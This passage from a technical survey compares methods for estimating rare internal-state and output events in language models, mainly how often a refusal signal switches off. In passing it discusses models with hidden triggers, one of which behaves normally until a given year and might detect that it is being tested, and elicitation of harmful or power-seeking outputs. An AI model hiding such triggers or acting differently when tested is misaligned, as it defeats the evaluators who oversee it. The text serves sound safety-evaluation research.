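If 40% of samples survive each level, reaching a rate of 1 in a million takes about 15 levels and 27 million proposed moves. Each move runs only the last step of the model, so this takes much less compute than 27 million full runs.

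The result is a rate over synthetic activations, so its accuracy depends on how well the prior matches real ones. The sampler may reach activations that no text produces. The prior also ignores ways in which coordinates become extreme together. Parulekar and Liu found some severe underestimates and traced them to the prior's tails rather than to the sampler making too few moves. They tested the method only on models with one to four layers, using strings of independently drawn tokens as input. A later section compares its accuracy with that of other methods.

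Multilevel splitting would add little if the off-event were a low projection at the same layer. Under the prior, a projection is a weighted sum of independent Student-t variables, and standard numerical methods can compute its tail probability without splitting. The estimated rate would then depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail. For example, a normal variable falls 4.75 standard deviations below its mean about once in a million draws, but a Student-t variable with five degrees of freedom does so about once in 1,200.

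### Weighted Ensemble: splitting unfinished answers

A language model writes one token at a time, so we can also split texts while the model is still writing them, much as Kahn and Harris split particles inside the shield. Liu and colleagues do this with Weighted Ensemble, a method from molecular simulation. They fix the prompt, so they estimate a rate over outputs.

The model writes N answers in parallel, each with a starting weight of 1/N. At regular checkpoints, the method sorts the unfinished answers into bins and draws new copies within each bin, so that every occupied bin has about the same number of answers. It divides each bin's total weight equally among its copies, and the model continues each copy independently. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that show the event.

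Suppose 990 of 1,000 unfinished answers look harmless and 10 look as if they might turn toxic. The method puts the two groups in separate bins and redraws 500 answers from each. Each harmless answer then has a weight of 0.00198, and each suspicious one has a weight of 0.00002. If 5 of the 500 suspicious answers end up toxic and no others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how the answers are sorted into bins. If a bin has total weight W and receives n copies, an answer of weight w gets n × w/W copies on average, and each copy weighs W/n. The product is w, so resampling doesn't change the answer's expected total weight. A poor choice of bins only makes the estimate noisier. The method needs no random walk, because copies diverge once the model samples different words for them.

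A good bin groups answers that are about equally likely to end in the event. Early in an answer, the score that defines the event is a weak predictor of how the answer will end, so Liu and colleagues first cluster answers by the tested model's own activations and switch to the event score later.

In one test, a model with 33 million parameters continued a children's story, and about 1.2 in 100,000 continuations were toxic. The best version of Weighted Ensemble was as precise as naive sampling with 2.16 times as many continuations. Sorting by the event score alone was only as precise as naive sampling with 0.38 times as many, and using random bins was only as precise as naive sampling with 0.18 times as many.

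A twofold saving is modest, and single runs were still very noisy. Estimates from the best version averaged 1.29 in 100,000, with a spread of 2.00 in 100,000 between runs. The average is close to the reference, but the reference is based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million, so it has an error of about 28%.

Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on larger models, using 1,024 answers per estimate. For disinformation requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the reference rate was 2.6%. At that rate, 1,024 ordinary answers would contain about 27 harmful ones, which is enough to estimate the rate with a relative error of about 19%. These tests therefore don't show how well splitting works for rare events.

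Researchers can reuse the weighted answers when the definition of the event changes, because the answers still come from the original model. This advantage doesn't depend on the size of the saving. In one test, Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of a toxic story after collecting the samples. Under the broadest definition, the versions that used activations gave estimates within about 2% of the reference, while two methods that learn a proposal gave estimates about 60% too low.

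### Twisted sampling

One of those two methods was twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which also works on unfinished answers. It uses a twist function, ψ, an estimate of how likely an unfinished answer is to end in the target event. After t tokens, it aims to hold openings in proportion to

P(opening) × ψ_t(opening),

where P is the model's own probability. As *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) explains, the ideal intermediate targets give openings the same proportions as they have among finished texts from the target distribution. Importance weights correct for a poor twist function, but the estimate then becomes noisy.

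A good twist function is hard to learn for a very rare event because training produces few examples of it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, twisted sampling found no harmful answers to requests about illegal goods, although about 1 in 400 ordinary answers was harmful. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports that its version, which judged each opening by generating short continuations, didn't consistently beat naive sampling. Both results come from researchers proposing a competing method, so they may not show twisted sampling at its best.

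Weighted Ensemble shares four of its five authors with an earlier paper, dated August 2026, on adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo. It groups that method with others that fix a prompt and build a proposal distribution for its answers, so the method also estimates a rate over outputs.

### Splitting unfinished messages

Weighted Ensemble could estimate the base rate if the stand-in wrote users' messages, instead of the tested model writing answers. No published study appears to have tried this. Every ten tokens or so, the tested model would read each unfinished message, and the method would sort the messages by their state scores so far. Once a message was complete, the model would read it again, and the method would compute the final score just before the model's answer would begin. The estimate would be unbiased for messages written by the stand-in, and the method would not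 require computing a message's probability or designing moves that keep its score low.

The bins could also separate messages by language or format. A rare language would then keep its own share of the copies even if its early scores looked ordinary, provided that the initial sample included at least one message in that language. The reduction in computation would depend on how early the score starts to fall. If the last few words of a message switch the state off, the scores at earlier checkpoints don't predict it, and splitting does little better than naive sampling.

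## Can the rate be extrapolated without seeing the event?

Every method so far must find an off-event to estimate the rate. A scan that finds none gives only an upper limit, and importance sampling and splitting fail if their samplers never reach one. Extrapolation fits a pattern to ordinary contexts and extends it to the threshold, so it can estimate a rate even from a sample in which the state was always on.

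Wu and Hilton describe a model whose chance of producing a given output is easy to estimate, even though no sampler could feasibly find an input that produces it. The model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random. If the outputs behave like random bits, each one has a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

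The problem is much harder if a model computes the hash internally and switches off its refusal signal for one particular value. The rate is still about 1 in 10⁷⁷, but the model's scores on ordinary text look exactly like those of a model without the trigger. Fitting a pattern to the scores can't reveal the trigger, so someone would have to examine the network itself.

### Recombining activations

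Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation fits a distribution to a model's activations or logits. The event is again that a chosen target token becomes the model's most likely next token. The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference, subtracts the highest logit from the target's logit on each input and treats the difference as normally distributed. The difference is zero when the target is the most likely token. If the average difference is −10 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is five standard deviations above average, so the estimated rate is about one in 3.5 million inputs.

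Applying this to a state score would take only the mean and standard deviation of the logged scores. But Wu and Hilton adjust the formula with four constants, which they tune on tokens with known true probabilities. A developer would not have the true probabilities of rare off-events to tune on. The assumption that the scores are normally distributed is also doubtful. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, explains that when the team modelled logits as normal, the bulk of the distribution was a poor guide to its tails.

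Their other method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, grew out of that failure. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on n inputs and record the final-layer activation v for each.
2. Whiten the activations, which means rescaling them so that all coordinates are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The whitened activation is u = A⁻¹(v − μ), where μ is the mean and AAᵀ is the covariance matrix.
3. Choose a direction d of length 1, and split each u into a part a along d and a remainder b.
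4. Combine every a with every b, and count how many of the n² combinations would make the model output the target.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect a rate of 1 in a billion. The program can count the combinations that produce the target without testing each one, because for any given b, the values of a that produce it form a single interval. It can sort the a values and look up how many fall inside that interval.

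The gain depends on how evenly the event depends on the two parts, a and b. In a simplified case with normally distributed variables, Wu and Hilton show that an event with probability p takes about p^(−1/2) samples if a and b matter equally. For a rate of 1 in a million, that is about 1,000 samples. If b counts twice as much as a, it takes about p^(−5/9), or 2,200. If only a matters, recombining doesn't help, and the method needs about a million samples, as naive sampling does.

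Wu and Hilton point d towards the shortest whitened activation that produces the target. With that choice, the method would fail for the simplest kind of off-event, a low projection at the same layer. The off region would lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the shortest route to it would run along the score's direction, so all of the score would end up in a. Choosing d at 45 degrees to that direction would split the score evenly between a and the rest of the activation. A stricter off-event that requires several low scores would also be closer to the problem the method was designed for.

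The main weakness is that uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Suppose an off-event requires both a and b to equal −3. In 99 of 100 contexts, both are 0. In the other one, an unusual format sets each to −3 or 3 with equal probability and independent signs, so the two parts are uncorrelated overall. The true off-rate is 1/100 × 1/4, or 1 in 400. But each part equals −3 in only 1 of 200 contexts, so recombining them gives 1/200 × 1/200, or 1 in 40,000. This estimate is 100 times too low because recombining assumes the parts are independent, when the same format moves both.

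The method can also overestimate the rate. If half of the unusual contexts move only a and the other half move only b, an off-event never happens, yet the method estimates a rate of 1 in 160,000. More samples don't fix either error. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples than its usual budget, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of their importance samplers. They attribute this to the independence assumption.

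The method needs no formula for the input distribution. ARC points out that both extrapolation methods could work on other kinds of input without changes, so a developer could use activations from a real log. The same activations can also be used for every target, whereas the importance samplers need new samples for each.

### Forecasting from the ten highest values

If the bulk of a sample is a poor guide to its tail, one remedy is to fit only the extremes. Jones and colleagues do this with elicitation probabilities, the chance that a sampled answer to a query shows some behaviour. They convert each probability p to an elicitation score,

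ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the largest values of many different quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of queries above a high score falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log Pr[score > ψ] = aψ + b.

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in an evaluation set, then extend the line to rarer queries. Their theoretical reason for expecting this pattern is an analogy with how a model's error falls during training, so the main evidence for the pattern is how well the forecasts work.

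Suppose 1% of queries have an elicitation probability p above 1 in 10,000, and 0.1% have one above 1 in 1,000. −log p then falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. On the fitted line, it falls by another quarter each time the share of queries shrinks tenfold, so it reaches 3.9 for the top 0.001%, a probability of about 1 in 50. Someone who evaluated 1,000 queries would therefore predict that 1 query in 100,000 produces the behaviour at least 2% of the time.

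For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured each query's elicitation probability, which is how likely a Claude model was to respond with a particular harmful answer or its key word. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 queries and the chance of at least one bad output among up to 500,000. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the elicitation scores.

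The table shows the average errors on a logarithmic scale, converted to factors. The last row comes from a separate test of misaligned actions, such as seeking power.

| Quantity forecast | Ten highest scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | about 50 | about 240 |
| Chance of at least one bad output | about 20 | about 300 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | about 6 | about 4,500 |
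| Share of system prompts above a threshold | about 11 | about 13,000 |

The results are most encouraging for the share of queries above a threshold, the measure most like the base rate. Fitting all of the scores did worse as the evaluation set grew, because matching the bulk more precisely still gave the wrong shape in the tail. When Jones and colleagues averaged forecasts from many evaluation sets, the error for the method that uses only the ten highest scores fell to a factor of about 2.4. Much of the error in a single forecast therefore depends on which queries happen to be in the top ten.

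The system prompts in the last row were instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, so this test is closer to ordinary use than the requests about dangerous substances. But a model wrote all the prompts, and the measured behaviour was choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question.

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but some of the rest were far off. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates made up 34% of these forecasts, compared with 72% when the researchers fitted all the scores. In a test of choosing between two models for adversarial search, the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. All the tests drew evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution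 and extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas a popular product can receive billions of messages.

Extrapolation has since taken other forms, such as Pernice and Aranguri's 2026 method, which follows a trend across blended models instead of across queries.

### Extending the tail of a state score

A state score suits this approach in one respect, because it needs only one reading per context, whereas Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query to measure the elicitation probability of a general behaviour.

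Suppose, using invented numbers, that a log contains 100,000 independent contexts that call for refusal. Of these, 100 score at or below 4.0 and 10 score at or below 3.5, so the share falls tenfold over that half point. The off-threshold is 1.5, which is five half points below 4.0. If the share keeps falling tenfold per half point, the conditional off-rate is 1/1,000 × 1/10⁵, or 1 in 100 million.

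That figure is very sensitive to the slope. If k contexts score at or below 3.5, the estimate is

1/1,000 × (k/100)⁵.

With 16 such contexts instead of 10, the estimated rate rises about tenfold, to 1 in 10 million. Chance alone typically moves the number of contexts, k, by about 3 in either direction, which gives estimates ranging from 1 in 600 million to 1 in 27 million.

A fit to all 100 low scores would be more stable. Its slope would have a standard error of about 10%, which becomes a factor of 3 in the estimate after five tenfold steps. A fit to only the lowest ten would start closer to the threshold and need only four steps, but its slope would have an error of about 32%, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 18. However, the larger fit relies on contexts further from the tail, where the line may have a different slope.

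The line may also bend. A common model for tails, the generalised Pareto distribution, adds a shape parameter ξ:

Pr[ s ≤ 4 − y | s ≤ 4 ] = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the initial slope and ξ = 0 gives the straight line. With the same initial slope, ξ = 0.1 raises the estimate from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 2 million. With ξ = −0.1, the estimate is zero, because no score can fall below about 1.8. An estimate of ξ from 100 scores has a standard error of about 0.1, so these data couldn't tell the three cases apart.

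A separate cause of off-events is even harder to handle. Suppose one prompt template makes up 1 in a million of these contexts and always drives the score to 0. The true off-rate is then about 1 in a million, or 100 times the extrapolated rate. The log has about a 10% chance of containing the template. If it doesn't, the logged scores are the same as they would be if the template didn't exist, so fitting a different curve to them doesn't help.

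The log alone shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, by the rule of three. The far smaller extrapolated rate depends on assuming that whatever lowers scores to 3.5 is also the main cause of scores below 1.5.

A developer with a larger log can partly test that assumption by fitting the tail on a small random part of the log and comparing the forecast with the rest. With 10 million contexts, the developer could fit the tail on 100,000 and check the forecast at rates down to about 1 in a million. This would show whether the slope or shape was badly wrong, and it would probably detect the template too. It wouldn't reveal a trigger too rare to appear in the full log.

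### Deducing the rate from the network

Hilton uses another hidden trigger to argue for looking inside the model. Suppose a model checks on every input whether the year is 2032, and behaves normally until then. Testers could feed it fake news articles from that year, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies and infer that it is being tested. An algorithm that analyses the network could in principle find the check without an input that satisfies it.

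The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how such knowledge could produce a rate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of 1 in a million, and the structure of the model and its inputs shows that they are independent. The probability of the catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but estimating the three conditions separately takes only about 3 million. Quadratic Logit Decomposition also multiplies probabilities, but it assumes independence instead of deriving it from the structure.

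ARC conjectures that something similar is possible in general. Its "matching sampling principle" holds that an algorithm given a suitable explanation of a network's structure can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling, using about the same computation. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", which roughly means it deduces the answer instead of generalising from examples. If a network outputs 1 on 100 randomly chosen inputs, random sampling gives an estimate close to 1, but a mechanistic algorithm can count only those 100 inputs without an explanation of why the others should behave the same way.

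ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and the principle remains unproved. It also depends heavily on the explanation, which could be as long as the network's list of parameters and incomprehensible to people. Hilton acknowledges that an algorithm may be unable to find a deliberately hidden trigger efficiently unless the explanation reveals it. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training by tracking how the network's structure develops.

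The clearest success so far is for networks with no learned structure. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. An MLP is a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

Their algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates, layer by layer, statistics of the activations called cumulants, without running any input through the network. First- and second-order cumulants are means and covariances, and higher orders describe departures from a normal distribution. Tracking more orders makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation.

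Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the best version reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, as long as the required error is small enough. In experiments with the more common ReLU activation and a width of 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight, they were less efficient than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

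The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also tested rare events by estimating how often an output would exceed 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, its algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities near 1 in 570,000, where sampling would usually find nothing. The algorithm beat every alternative tested until the probability was almost as low as 1 in 57 million. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

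Depth remains a problem even with random weights. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest to improve on these algorithms. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that in the first phase, which used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give methods based on cumulants a better chance.

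Estimating a language model's off-rate this way would require solving two problems. The algorithm needs a formula for the input distribution, and real traffic doesn't have one. It also assumes that only low-order cumulants matter, but training can make specific higher-order ones important. By late 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models, includes one with 432 parameters, and ARC would consider matching random sampling on that model a major research breakthrough. The language models in the refusal experiments have billions of parameters.

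## Which estimator does best where the true rate is known?

Nobody knows the true off-rate of a refusal signal, so researchers can't check estimates of it directly. They can instead test the methods on rare events whose probabilities they have measured by brute force. Most of this work uses Wu and Hilton's benchmark, in which the rare event is an output rather than an internal state. The event occurs when a small language model, given a random input, produces one particular next token, called the target.

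### The benchmark

Wu and Hilton used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, English words or Spanish tokens. Every distribution draws its tokens independently. For each combination of model and distribution, they ran 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) and counted how often each token was the model's top prediction. From the tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, they picked 256 targets at random for each combination. Hexadecimal strings produced fewer than 256 such tokens in the larger models, so there are 5,926 targets rather than 6,144.

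These "true" rates are still estimates. Parulekar and Liu note that a rate of 1 in a billion is based on about four occurrences, which gives a relative error of about 48%. At 1 in 100 million, the error is about 15%. The methods' own errors are usually far larger.

Each method had a budget of 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. In that many random inputs, even the most common target would appear 0.66 times on average, so naive sampling would return zero for nearly all targets. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the extrapolation method that recombines parts of activations, can cover the whole range of target rates with the same inputs.

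### Scoring a very small number

Ordinary squared error is a poor score here, because the most common targets would dominate it. An estimate of 1 in a million for an event with a rate of 1 in a billion is a thousand times too high, but the absolute error is only about a millionth. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead. For a true rate p and an estimate p̂, it is

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

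The loss depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the estimated rate, and it is zero when they are equal. A tenfold underestimate gives a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, and a tenfold overestimate gives 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. For hundredfold errors, the losses are 94.4 and 3.6.

It is also a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they expect. Suppose a rate is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million. The estimate with the lowest expected loss is the average of the two, about 1 in 2 million, which also gives the right expected number of failures. The best estimate under squared error on a logarithmic scale, a common alternative, is 1 in 10 million, so a forecaster would do best by reporting about a fifth of the failures they expect.

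### The 2024 ranking

Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than naive sampling. Of the two importance samplers, the one that keeps tokens independent did better on the smaller models, and the Metropolis–Hastings sampler did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models behave less like linear functions of their input and depend more on combinations of tokens, which the independent sampler can't represent.

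The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had hoped that extrapolation would perform best. In the forum thread *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a commenter who refers to ARC's agenda as "our agenda" calls the ranking a negative result for that agenda, though not a conclusive one.

There are two reasons to doubt that ranking. The first is an error in the public code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Parulekar and Liu found that the code rejected some valid solutions when it searched for the direction along which to split activations. Their corrected version does better than the 2024 results, so the error may explain part of the method's poor performance.

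The other is how Wu and Hilton scored estimates of zero. Importance samplers return zero when none of their sampled inputs triggers the event, and the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced every estimate x with a·xᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss on the other targets in the same group, using those targets' true rates.

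This turns every zero into b, which is a sensible guess based on the true rates. For example, if a method always returns zero on targets split equally between rates of 1 in 10 million, 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, the best b is the average rate, 3.7 in 100 million, and the method's loss falls from infinity to about 1.3. That is slightly better than the loss of a method whose every estimate is ten times too high, even though always returning zero gives no information about any target. A developer with one unknown off-rate has no true rates to fit the formula to, and would be left with the zero.

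The formula also removes any consistent bias, so the 2024 ranking mostly reflects how well each method's estimates rise and fall with the true rates. The ranking is useful, but it doesn't show the accuracy a developer would get.

### A score that allows zeros

Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no fitted formula. They call it the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. With the weighting they use for most comparisons, it is

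loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ is zero. The exponent α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. When ε = 0, setting α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, while setting α = 1.5 gives the same loss for overestimates and underestimates by the same factor. That loss is 3.0 for a factor of ten and 16.2 for a factor of a hundred.

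They scored four methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark without adjusting the estimates. The fourth was their own GA-AMLS, the splitting method that moves activations instead of text. The table shows average losses over the eight distributions, where lower is better.

| Method | Symmetric (α = 1.5): 1, 2, 4 layers | Underestimates cost more (α = 2): 1, 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent-token importance sampler | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
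| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampler | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

The importance samplers, which did best in 2024, now come last in every column because they so often return zero for the rarest targets. Their order still changes with model size, as Wu and Hilton reported.

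Which of the other two methods does better depends on how the loss treats underestimates. When it penalizes errors in both directions equally, GA-AMLS does clearly better in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well in the two-layer model. When it penalizes underestimates more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition does better in all 24 combinations of model and distribution, because its estimates are too high. In most combinations its loss at α = 2 is around 5, the same as for an estimate about 400 times too high. GA-AMLS is less biased overall, but it sometimes underestimates severely, and a few such misses are enough to make its average loss at α = 2 very high.

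Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on how the estimate will be used. Auditors checking for catastrophic failures might prefer estimates that err high, while a team that would waste effort on false alarms might prefer GA-AMLS. This is reasonable, but an estimate 400 times too high would be hard to act on, since a model that fails once in a billion contexts could appear to fail once in 2.5 million.

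All four methods have worse average scores than guessing the same rate for every target without running a model. Guessing 1 in 10 million would score about 5 on the symmetric loss, and guessing 1 in a million would score about 2.5 at α = 2. These guesses do well only because the benchmark's range is known in advance, so they can't be wrong by more than a factor of 100 or 1,000. A developer has no such range. Still, the comparison shows that a method can do best on this benchmark without being accurate.

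### How firm is the reversal?

The near tie in the two-layer model comes from one distribution, hexadecimal strings, on which GA-AMLS scores 273 and Quadratic Logit Decomposition scores 66. Averaged over the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS scores 19 and Quadratic Logit Decomposition scores 52. In the two larger models, Quadratic Logit Decomposition does slightly better on English words, probably the closest of the eight distributions to ordinary text.

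GA-AMLS's lead also comes mostly from the rarest targets. For targets more common than about 1 in 2 million, Quadratic Logit Decomposition does better in the two-layer and four-layer models. After Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the noisiest true rates, GA-AMLS no longer led everywhere on the symmetric loss.

The constant ε complicates the comparison for the rarest targets because it limits the penalty for underestimating them. At the value used for the symmetric loss, an estimate of zero incurs a loss of about 3,400 if the true rate is 1 in 100,000, but only about 30 if it is 1 in a billion. Among targets rarer than about 1 in 200 million, a method that always returned zero would score between 33 and 69, better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which scores 95 to 139. The loss is therefore not really symmetric for these targets. But GA-AMLS also leads in all three models on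 squared logarithmic error, which has no such limit, and the overall ranking held when Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude. GA-AMLS would therefore probably still lead without the limit, though by less.

The methods also used different amounts of computation. For one target in the two-layer model, GA-AMLS took 408 seconds, the importance samplers took 72 and 132, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition took 1.3. Some of the zeros might disappear if the importance samplers ran for as long as GA-AMLS.

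### Errors that repeated runs don't reveal

Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and Quadratic Logit Decomposition five times on each of 264 targets. Runs on the same target typically agreed to within about 25%. Across targets, however, the standard deviation of the errors was 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude for GA-AMLS and 0.6 to 1.8 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, depending on the model and distribution. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore almost no evidence that an estimate is accurate.

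Much of the error in GA-AMLS comes from the distribution it assumes for activations. On 12 targets from the hexadecimal distribution, the default assumption gave one estimate that was at least 1,000 times too low. Assuming a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, gave 11 such estimates. Changing the default to let coordinates take extreme values together gave none. These counts are rough because there were only 12 targets.

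Repeated runs of importance sampling can also understate its error by missing rare, very high estimates. In the earlier example of a proposal that rarely produces one language, 99% of runs gave estimates about ten times too low and 1% gave estimates about 90 times too high. The true mean squared relative error is about 80. Someone who repeated the run 50 times would have a 60% chance of seeing none of the high estimates, in which case they would calculate an error of 0.81.

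*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* therefore uses the quantile log error, which is how many orders of magnitude 95% of runs fall within of the true rate. In the example it is 1, whether or not any run gives a high estimate. Its drawback is that it ignores the worst 5% of runs.

The same study has much more precise true rates for answers to a fixed prompt than for inputs. Its main event is a chosen token appearing anywhere in an answer. For each answer, the researchers add up the probability that the model gives the token at each step, stopping once the token appears. The average of this sum is exactly the probability of the event, and every answer contributes to it, even those without the token. For the rarest events tested, near 1 in a billion, the relative error is about 1%, compared with 48% for counting 4.3 billion inputs.

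The method tested is importance sampling, with a retrained copy of the model as the proposal. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in GPT-2 Small, 128 answers per estimate gave an average quantile log error of 1.2, or a factor of about 16. Importance sampling can therefore produce nonzero estimates at such rates. But the proposal was trained on the probability of the target token itself, which is about as helpful as a training signal can be.

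### From tokens to internal states

The lessons about scoring also apply to off-rates. Before choosing a method, a developer has to decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The developer also has to treat an estimate of zero as a failure to find the event rather than as a rate. The ranking of the estimators is much less likely to apply to off-rates.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition and GA-AMLS would probably do worse on real messages than on independent tokens. One reason is that both methods assume the parts of an activation vary independently. Natural text has a topic, language and format, which independent tokens lack, and these features can move many parts of an activation at once, breaking that assumption.

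The benchmark's events also differ from off-events. A benchmark event occurs when a target token's logit exceeds more than 48,000 others at the last layer. An off-event may be a single low projection in a middle layer, in which case both methods reduce to an assumption about the shape of one tail. The benchmark also averages over thousands of targets, but a developer has only one or a few off-events, and any method could estimate those badly by chance.

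Model size also matters. The ranking of the importance samplers changed between one-layer and four-layer models, so there is little reason to expect the same ranking in an 80-layer model. No published benchmark appears to provide true rates for an internal state over natural text. Building one for a small open model would be fairly simple, since a stand-in could generate many millions of messages and the model would only have to process them.

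### The five routes compared

The table covers the methods as researchers have used them so far, on internal states, tokens or outputs. The last column gives the most likely direction of error.

| Route | What it needs | Randomness it covers | Rates it can reach | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning a corpus | A log of real contexts and a reliable check on flagged ones | Inputs as users write them; outputs too, if the model answers | About 1 in n, for n independent contexts | Too high from false alarms, too low from missed events |
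| Adversarial search | A score to optimise | Neither, since the search chooses the inputs | None; at best a lower bound | Bound far too low; success rate easily mistaken for a high base rate |
| Importance sampling | A proposal that covers the event, and the probability of each text | Inputs from a stand-in, or outputs for a fixed prompt | 1 in a billion in tests on outputs; often zero for the rarest inputs | Too low |
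| Splitting | A stand-in that can generate text, and a score that changes gradually | Inputs from a stand-in, or outputs for a fixed prompt | About 1 in 4,300 for prompts; 1 in a billion for synthetic activations | Too low when it misses a cause |
| Extrapolation | Scores or activations from ordinary contexts, and an assumed pattern | Usually inputs | No fixed limit; tested to 1 in a billion | Either way: too high for recombined activations, too low for hidden causes |

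Extrapolation assumes a pattern that may not hold in every setting. Pernice and Aranguri, who extrapolate across blended models, say the trend they rely on is empirical and may not hold elsewhere.

### Checking one method against another

The off-rate may be too small to count, but a developer can raise the threshold until the event is common enough to count. Similarly, both benchmark studies tuned their methods on targets with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which naive sampling can measure.

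For a state score, the developer could choose a threshold that about 1 in 10,000 logged contexts fall below, so that a million contexts contain about 100 such events. Counting these events lets the developer check the stand-in against the log, and check an extrapolation from part of the log against the rest. To test splitting, the developer can run it on the stand-in and compare its estimate with a plain count of events in text from the stand-in. If the two clearly disagree, the error is in the splitting sampler, because both use the same distribution.

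A method that fails where the true rate is known shouldn't be trusted at lower rates. Passing is weaker evidence, because errors can grow as events become rarer. In the one-layer model, the symmetric loss of Quadratic Logit Decomposition corresponds to estimates about 80 times too high for the most common targets and about 5,000 times too high for the rarest. Correcting for the error measured on the most common targets would still leave estimates for the rarest about 60 times too high.

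It is therefore better to compare the methods at several thresholds and see whether the error grows as the rate falls. If extrapolation overestimates the rate by a factor of 2 at 1 in 1,000 and by a factor of 4 at 1 in 10,000, the error doubles with each tenfold drop in the rate. At that pace, the estimate would be 128 times too high at 1 in a billion.

When a rate is too low to confirm by counting, the developer can still compare splitting with extrapolation. Splitting tends to miss causes and give low estimates, while recombining activations tends to give high ones, so close agreement between them would be more reassuring than agreement between two runs of the same method. If they differ by a factor of 1,000, the developer should report both estimates. The true rate could still be higher than both, since neither method is likely to detect a trigger that depends on one exact string.

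## What does the rate say about harmful behaviour?

An off-event does no harm by itself. A model can still refuse when its refusal signal is low, and it can give a harmful answer when the signal is high. Let H be the event that the model does something harmful. Then

Pr[H] = Pr[off] × Pr[H | off] + Pr[on] × Pr[H | on].

Scanning, splitting and the other methods estimate only Pr[off].

In an invented example, a model meets 100,000 contexts that call for refusal, and the state is off in 1 of every 500. The model gives a harmful answer in half of the off cases and in 1% of the on cases. The 200 off cases lead to 100 harmful answers and the other 99,800 lead to 998, for a total of 1,098. Halving the off-rate lowers the total by only 4%, to 1,049. But if the model gives a harmful answer in only 1 of 10,000 on cases, halving the off-rate cuts the total from about 110 to 60. The off-rate is therefore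 a useful safety measure only when the model rarely gives harmful answers with the state on.

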